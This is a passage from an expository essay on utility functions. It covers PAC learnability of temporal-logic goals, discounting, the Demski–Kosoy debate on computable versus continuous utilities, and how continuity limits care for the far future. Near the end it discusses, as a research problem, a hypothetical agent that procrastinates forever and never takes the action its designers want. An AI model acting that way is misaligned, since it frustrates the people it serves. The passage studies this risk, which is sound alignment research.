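Their example has two possible environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and wants to reach a state h eventually. It has two actions. One moves it to h with probability p, and the other moves it to a state q with probability p. Each action otherwise leaves it in g. The agent can never leave h or q. The environments differ only in which action can lead to h and which to q.

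If it always takes the right action, it reaches h with probability 1, however small p is. If it always takes the wrong one, it never does. Until a sample shows a move out of g, the agent can only guess which environment it is in, and the chance of seeing such a move in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. Yang and colleagues derive from this that any PAC algorithm needs at least

log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

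samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 1,609 samples if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no finite number is enough for every environment.

With discounting, the same rare move has little effect on expected utility. Suppose reaching h at step t is worth 0.9^t. If p is one in a million, the best policy has an expected utility of only about 0.000009, so an agent that wants to be within 0.01 of the best can take either action. For the choice to make a difference of 0.01, p must be at least about 0.0011, and then 2,051 samples include a move out of g with probability 90%. The discounted agent can learn its objective because late arrivals add almost nothing to its utility, though they might matter a great deal to someone who wanted it to reach h eventually.

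The general proof adapts this example to every formula that no fixed number of steps settles. For some of these formulas, there is a history that repeats one block of symbols forever and makes the formula true, but changing how the history continues after any number of repetitions can make the formula false. For the others, true and false are swapped. The fooling test uses the same pattern, except that here the time of the change is random. The agent repeats the block while it waits in the starting region, and a rare transition determines how the history continues.

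The researchers also ran existing temporal-logic algorithms on the example, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. As p fell, the algorithms needed more and more samples to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time. An engineer who doesn't know p therefore can't tell from the number of samples whether the learned policy is nearly optimal.

### Guarantees with no known stopping point

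The impossibility depends on the agent knowing nothing about the transition probabilities. If the agent knows a positive lower bound on the nonzero probabilities, PAC algorithms exist for these objectives. The 2021 paper also mentions an algorithm that reports the best ε it can guarantee within a time budget, though that ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

Discounted substitutes have the same difficulty in a less obvious form. If p is one in a million, the discount factor must be within about 10^(−8) of 1 for the right action to have a value of 0.99. The agent doesn't know p, so it doesn't know which factor to use. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that choosing such settings remains a problem for algorithms with optimality guarantees, and that bad choices can cause poor policies or slow learning. Discounting can also favour the wrong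 policy even when the agent knows all the probabilities. With a factor of 0.9, a one-half chance of reaching the goal at step 1 is worth 0.45, while reaching it for certain at step 10 is worth about 0.35.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) avoids both discounting and prior knowledge by guessing a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities and revising the guess. At stage k, the guess is 2^(−k), and the algorithm takes enough samples to find a policy that, if the guess is correct, is within 2^(−k) of the best with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

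The assumption eventually becomes true and stays true. In a finite environment, there is also a gap in value between the best and next-best deterministic policies that look only at the current state. Once 2^(−k) is smaller than this gap, a nearly best policy of this kind must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and every policy the algorithm outputs after some stage is optimal.

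In the example with p equal to one in a million, the assumption becomes true at stage 20. The probability that this stage or any later one fails is at most 2^(−19), or about two in a million. Palasamudram and colleagues found that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks. They contrast their result with a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues, which has a "regret-free" guarantee but can still produce infinitely many suboptimal policies.

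The new guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it gives no bound on when the policies become optimal. The stage at which they do depends on the unknown probabilities, so the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage. Limit computable utilities have the same drawback.

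## Should an agent's utility function have to be computable?

A designer who can choose an agent's utility function has good reason to choose a continuous one, because a best policy then exists and an agent can learn to come close to it. The claim that every agent that runs on a computer must have a computable utility function is stronger. It would rule out the button utility for all such agents, although wanting a button pressed at some time, no matter when, seems coherent.

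*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against requiring utility functions to be computable, a requirement that belongs to a view Demski calls "reductive utility". On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent has a computable utility function that assigns each world a number. Demski had met the view only in conversation, never in a written defence. The usual argument for computability is that the agent has to use its utility function in computations. For example, an agent that searches for good plans by scoring their outcomes has to be able to compute the scores.

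### Acting well without scoring histories

A computable agent has to compute its next action. It never observes a complete history, so it doesn't need to be able to compute the utility of one. For example, a one-line program that presses the button on day 0 gets the highest possible button utility, yet it contains no procedure for evaluating histories.

That case is easy because pressing costs nothing. In the discussion of the post, Demski describes a harder one, in which the agent also gets discounted daily rewards that can never outweigh the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if it ever presses and −10 if it never does, plus a discounted utility with g = 0.9 whose reward is 0 on the day of the first press and 1 on every other day. If the first press is on day n, the total is

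11 − 0.1 × 0.9^n,

and if the agent never presses, the total is −9. It always pays to wait one more day, so no policy is best, and no program can approximate this utility on every history. But a program that waits until day 22 and then presses gets within 0.01 of 11, which no policy can reach.

Here the designer used the formula for the utility to do the reasoning in advance. But an agent that receives its utility function as a black box, and can only try outcomes and compare their scores, needs the black box to halt. Demski grants that the argument for computability is most appealing for agents of this kind. It applies only to this way of building an agent, and other agents can act well without such a black box.

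Some decision theorists go further and say the agent doesn't have to calculate utilities at all. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild quotes the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, who take expected utility theory to claim only that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities. The philosopher James M. Joyce similarly requires only that a third party could represent the agent's preferences in this way, even if the agent lacks the concept of utility. On this view, a utility function describes preferences, so we have to ask whether computable preferences can always be described by a computable utility function.

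### Computable preferences over gambles

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes three things:

- The agent has a consistent ranking of all gambles, with ties allowed.
- If Q is at least as good as P, this stays true when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with any third gamble.
- No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. If Q lies between P and R, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q, and some mixture is no worse.

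An agent that satisfies these axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't give a method for computing that function.

Lopez-Wild proves that the utility function is computable if we strengthen the first axiom. The result covers gambles whose outcomes are binary histories, among other things. The stronger axiom requires preferences to be continuous, which means that if an agent strictly prefers P to Q, every gamble close enough to P is also strictly preferred to Q. It also places a requirement on simple gambles, which have finitely many possible outcomes, all from a fixed list such as the histories that end in zeros, with rational probabilities. For each simple gamble, a program must list sets of gambles that together make up everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and a program must do the same for everything strictly worse.

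In outline, the program computes a history's utility by comparing the history with gambles. We pick two simple gambles, R and a better one S, and give R utility 0 and S utility 1. A mixture that yields S with probability q and R otherwise then has utility q. Given a history h with utility between 0 and 1, the program searches the lists until it confirms that h is better than one such mixture and worse than another, whose values of q differ by less than e. The utility of h lies between those two values.

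An agent that maximizes the expected value of the button utility satisfies the three original axioms, as any expected-utility maximizer does, but it violates the stronger one. It prefers an even chance of pressing or never pressing to the certainty of 0000…, the history with no press. If its preferences were continuous, it would also prefer the even chance to the certainty of any history close enough to 0000…. But some of those histories contain a late press, and the agent prefers a certain press to an even chance of one.

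The classical von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't exclude the button utility. Writers often call its third axiom "continuity" too, but that axiom is about small changes in probability, whereas the stronger one also covers small changes in the outcomes. An agent with the button utility can even compute its preference between any two simple gambles, because each outcome is a finite string followed by zeros, and a program can check the string for a press. Only the stronger axiom rules this agent out, so Lopez-Wild's theorem can't show that a rational agent's preferences must satisfy that axiom.

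Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. For binary histories, a computable utility function generates preferences that satisfy the stronger axiom. The proof needs a computable form of compactness, and Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the result holds without it. The converse fails for unbounded utilities, because a gamble with infinite expected utility is infinitely better than the others, which the third axiom forbids.

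### Utilities with a finite description

Kosoy has another reason to prefer computable utilities. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* measures a policy's agency by how well the policy maximizes some computable utility function, minus a penalty for the complexity of that function and of the agent's universal prior. The policy's score is the highest that any pair of utility function and prior achieves. Kosoy interprets this score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A contrived utility function that merely rewards following the policy typically does badly, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing the policy.

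Kosoy hopes to use the measure to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. There is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but for policies with very high scores the best interpretations might agree. One intended application is an AI system that infers its user's goals this way and pursues them.

The measure requires utility functions to have finite descriptions, and many uncomputable ones do. For example, a program of a few lines can print rising estimates of the button utility. We could measure the complexity of any limit computable utility by the length of the shortest program that produces its estimates. This wouldn't make the measure any less practical, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity or the universal prior either. So this is a reason to require utilities that someone can specify, which is weaker than requiring computability and doesn't imply continuity.

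Kosoy also objects that a best policy may not exist if the utility function isn't continuous. But upper semicontinuity is enough to ensure that one exists, and the utility function that rewards never committing a forbidden act is upper semicontinuous even though it isn't computable.

### Values for events instead of histories

Demski's alternative starts from what the agent can think about. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the basic objects are events, such as "the agent presses the button this week". We can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", and each possible event has a probability P and a value V. If two events A and B can't both happen, their values must satisfy

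V(A or B) = (P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

For example, suppose that pressing is worth 10 and never pressing is worth −10, and the agent has these beliefs:

| Event | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Presses this week | 0.60 | 10 |
| First presses later | 0.24 | 10 |
| Never presses | 0.16 | −10 |
| First presses later, or never | 0.40 | 2 |
| Any of these | 1.00 | 6.8 |

The fourth value is the weighted average of the two above it, (2.4 − 1.6)/0.4 = 2, and the last is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If the week passes without a press, the agent needs only this finite table to update its valuation of its situation from 6.8 to 2.

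The Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't require complete worlds. A world would be an event so specific that nothing could be added to it, and its axioms assume that no such events exist. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

Any utility function, together with a probability distribution, gives values of this kind if we let V(A) be the expected utility given A. Demski had heard that one can also go from values back to a utility function, but only by a non-constructive method that he hadn't seen. A simple method works for histories over a finite alphabet with bounded values. Let V(x) be the value of the event that the history begins with the string x. By the formula above, V(x) is the weighted average of the values of its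 one-symbol extensions. These values therefore form a martingale, and Joseph Doob proved that bounded martingales converge with probability 1. So, with probability 1, V approaches a limit as we read further along a history, and these limits define a utility function with the right expected values.

If a program can compute V(x) for every string, the resulting utility function is limit computable, except perhaps on a set of histories with probability 0. In the button example, V stays at 10 after a press and, if the agent assigns positive probability to never pressing the button, falls towards −10 along 0000…. Demski is therefore right that an agent can have computable values without a computable utility function. On histories over a finite alphabet, though, an agent whose values are defined on events still has a utility function, and the requirement that it be computable is replaced by something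 close to limit computability.

The agent must still be able to compute its values, and Kosoy's example of a button controlled by a random program shows that it sometimes can't. Standard probability theory includes a rule called countable additivity, which requires the chance that the button is ever pressed to equal the sum of the chances of a first press on each day. No program can compute that sum for Kosoy's button. Demski argues elsewhere in the discussion that an agent needn't obey countable additivity, because it can't enforce the rule by checking finitely many of its beliefs.

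Without countable additivity, an agent that faces Kosoy's button can assign probability 1 to "the button is pressed at some time", whatever the daily chances add up to. A program can compute all the agent's beliefs, and any finite number of them are consistent. But after a million days without a press, the agent is still certain that a press will come, and if the random program never halts, the agent stays certain forever. Giving up countable additivity makes the values computable, but it lets the agent hold a false belief that no observation corrects.

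Demski's preferred version of the idea uses logical induction, a method developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily find a set of bets that exploits them. The agent has expectations about utility just as it does about other quantities, and it doesn't need an underlying utility function.

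Demski admits that such an agent could procrastinate forever if delay brings some benefit, as in the example with daily rewards. Each day it expects to press later, so it waits, and it ends up with −9. Logical induction doesn't guarantee true beliefs about uncomputable questions, such as whether a program halts or whether an agent ever stops procrastinating. Demski compares the agent's belief that it will press later to the belief that there are numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is false of the ordinary numbers but leads to no contradiction. He regards this risk as a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and leaves open what feedback would prevent it.

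### Kosoy's objections and Demski's answers

Kosoy accepts one of Demski's complaints about reductive utility: an agent shouldn't have to know microscopic physics before it can have values, and its utility function shouldn't have to change when its theory of physics does. But Kosoy would solve this without giving up utility functions, by defining utility on a description of the world in terms of the things the agent cares about.

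Kosoy doubts that anyone needs the extra generality of uncomputable utility functions. Researchers still understand little about rational agents with computable ones, and it is often better to understand the simplest interesting case before extending it. Kosoy also finds discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated. In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy adds that a complete alternative would include a language for the propositions, a rule for updating their values, and proofs that agents of this kind behave well, none of which the post offers.

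These objections reflect a general view about method. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defends expected utility mainly by pointing to the theories built on it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. On this view, a critic should offer either a demonstrably better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. Kosoy doesn't think logical induction is that alternative yet. Its guarantees are about the accuracy of beliefs, not about achieving goals, and they hold only in the limit, without useful bounds on how long convergence takes.

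Demski replies that the aim is to cover every preference a rational agent could have, meaning every preference that others can't exploit, so that the theory doesn't rule out preferences people actually hold. He suspects this will eventually help prove guarantees about learning, but says he has done nothing to test that intuition. He also doubts that people's values will ever settle into a function of some fixed list of things. Reconciling an economist's view of what matters with a hippie's, for example, takes philosophical work that might never end. Kosoy sees no reason why a theory of rationality should settle how people do this, and would treat human preferences as changing over time in ways an AI system has to learn.

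Where no best policy exists, Demski would ask for a bound on how much utility the agent loses. This works in the example with daily rewards because the agent knows the payoffs and controls the button. If it presses on day 22, it loses less than 0.01. In the earlier example, where an agent must reach a goal "eventually" in one of two unknown environments, no fixed number of samples guarantees a small loss. So a bound on loss answers Kosoy's point that a best policy may not exist, but it does not resolve the difficulty with learning.

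No one can reliably tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so Demski would rely on human judgment. If people who looked at the agent's behaviour would tell it to press the button now, the agent is misaligned.

Neither side has carefully studied whether people have discontinuous preferences. Nobody cares much about a button, but some people care whether humanity ever dies out, and care about people who will live at arbitrarily distant times. Continuity restricts how they can care about these things.

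### Continuity and the far future

For any margin, such as 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a continuous utility function over a finite alphabet has a horizon, a date after which all later events together can change the utility by at most that margin. This is true even if those events include the end of a civilisation that would otherwise flourish forever.

Continuity doesn't limit how late the date can be. The average reward over the first 10^100 steps is continuous and weights all those steps equally. The weights don't have to shrink exponentially either. If the reward at step t has weight 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), the weights add up to 1, and the steps from n on contribute at most 1/(n + 1). The first 99 steps then fix the utility to within 0.01, and the first 999,999 fix it to within one in a million. With exponential discounting and g = 0.9, the first 44 and 132 steps are enough for the same precision.

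But a continuous utility function on binary histories cannot treat all times equally unless it gives every history the same utility. Suppose U is continuous, and swapping the symbols at any two positions never changes the utility. Take a history s with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, and any other history t. For every n, finitely many swaps can turn the first n symbols of s into those of t. The swaps leave the utility at U(s), and the rearranged histories converge to t as n grows, so U(t) = U(s) by continuity. Since t could be any history, U is constant.

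Economists have studied this conflict since Peter Diamond's 1965 work on infinite streams of income or consumption. In *Future-blindness and the product topology*, Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) summarize his result as showing that no ranking of such streams can be continuous, treat all generations equally and respect Pareto efficiency, which favours changes that help some generations and harm none. They quote Lars-Gunnar Svensson's remark that in infinite-dimensional spaces a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement".

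Andrade and colleagues identify the value judgement that belongs to the product topology. They work with bounded sequences of real numbers, where each number is the amount consumed at one date. Suppose an agent strictly prefers stream x to stream y. We now improve y, but only after date n, and we may offer larger and larger improvements as n gets later. The agent's preferences are "eventually blind" if, for every such scheme, it still prefers x once n is late enough. They prove that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology for which every continuous preference is eventually blind. (A finer topology counts more preferences as continuous, and "locally convex" is a technical condition that most topologies used in this field meet.)

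Continuity in the product topology is stronger than ordinary impatience. The utility x_0/2 + x_1/4 + x_2/8 + … discounts heavily but is discontinuous. If an agent gets nothing up to date k and 2^(k+1) at every later date, the utility is exactly 1, however large k is. As k grows, these streams converge to the stream of zeros, whose utility is 0. The discounted sum becomes continuous if we first replace each amount x by x/(1 + |x|), which lies between −1 and 1. It still depends on the amount at every date. The agent is "blind" to the distant future only in the sense that sufficiently late changes can't reverse a strict preference, and how late they must be depends on the streams and on the changes.

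The theorem describes topologies, and an individual preference can be eventually blind without being continuous. In one example from the paper, an agent looks only at the first date on which two streams differ and prefers the stream with more at that date.

Andrade and colleagues study a different space from that of histories over a finite alphabet. On these histories, with rewards between 0 and 1, compensation cannot keep growing, so the plain discounted sum is continuous. Discounting still makes the utility insensitive to the distant future in a similar way. With g = 0.9, suppose one history is better than another by 0.02. Changing everything after the first 44 steps moves each utility by at most 0.0097, so no such changes can reverse the order.

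Economists can avoid this by choosing another notion of closeness. In the sup-norm topology, the distance between two streams is the largest difference at any date, so moving a benefit further into the future doesn't make it negligible. With rewards of 0 and 1, any two different streams are at distance 1, so every utility function is continuous. But this topology doesn't match what a program can learn by reading finitely many symbols. Requiring a computable utility function on histories means accepting the product topology, which limits how much the distant future can matter.

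Those who reject that limit can use a discontinuous utility function, such as the long-run average, but that average has the opposite fault, since a million years of misery don't change it if bliss follows forever.

An agent can also discount through its beliefs instead of its utility function. Suppose it values every step at which a civilisation survives equally, and thinks that the civilisation reaches step t with probability 0.999^t. The expected number of steps is then 1,000, which a program can compute, even though the number is infinite for a history in which the civilisation never ends. These beliefs give such a history probability 0, but a universal prior gives it positive probability, because a short program can generate a civilisation that lasts forever whatever the agent does. The expected total is then infinite for every policy, and the agent has no basis for choosing between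 them.
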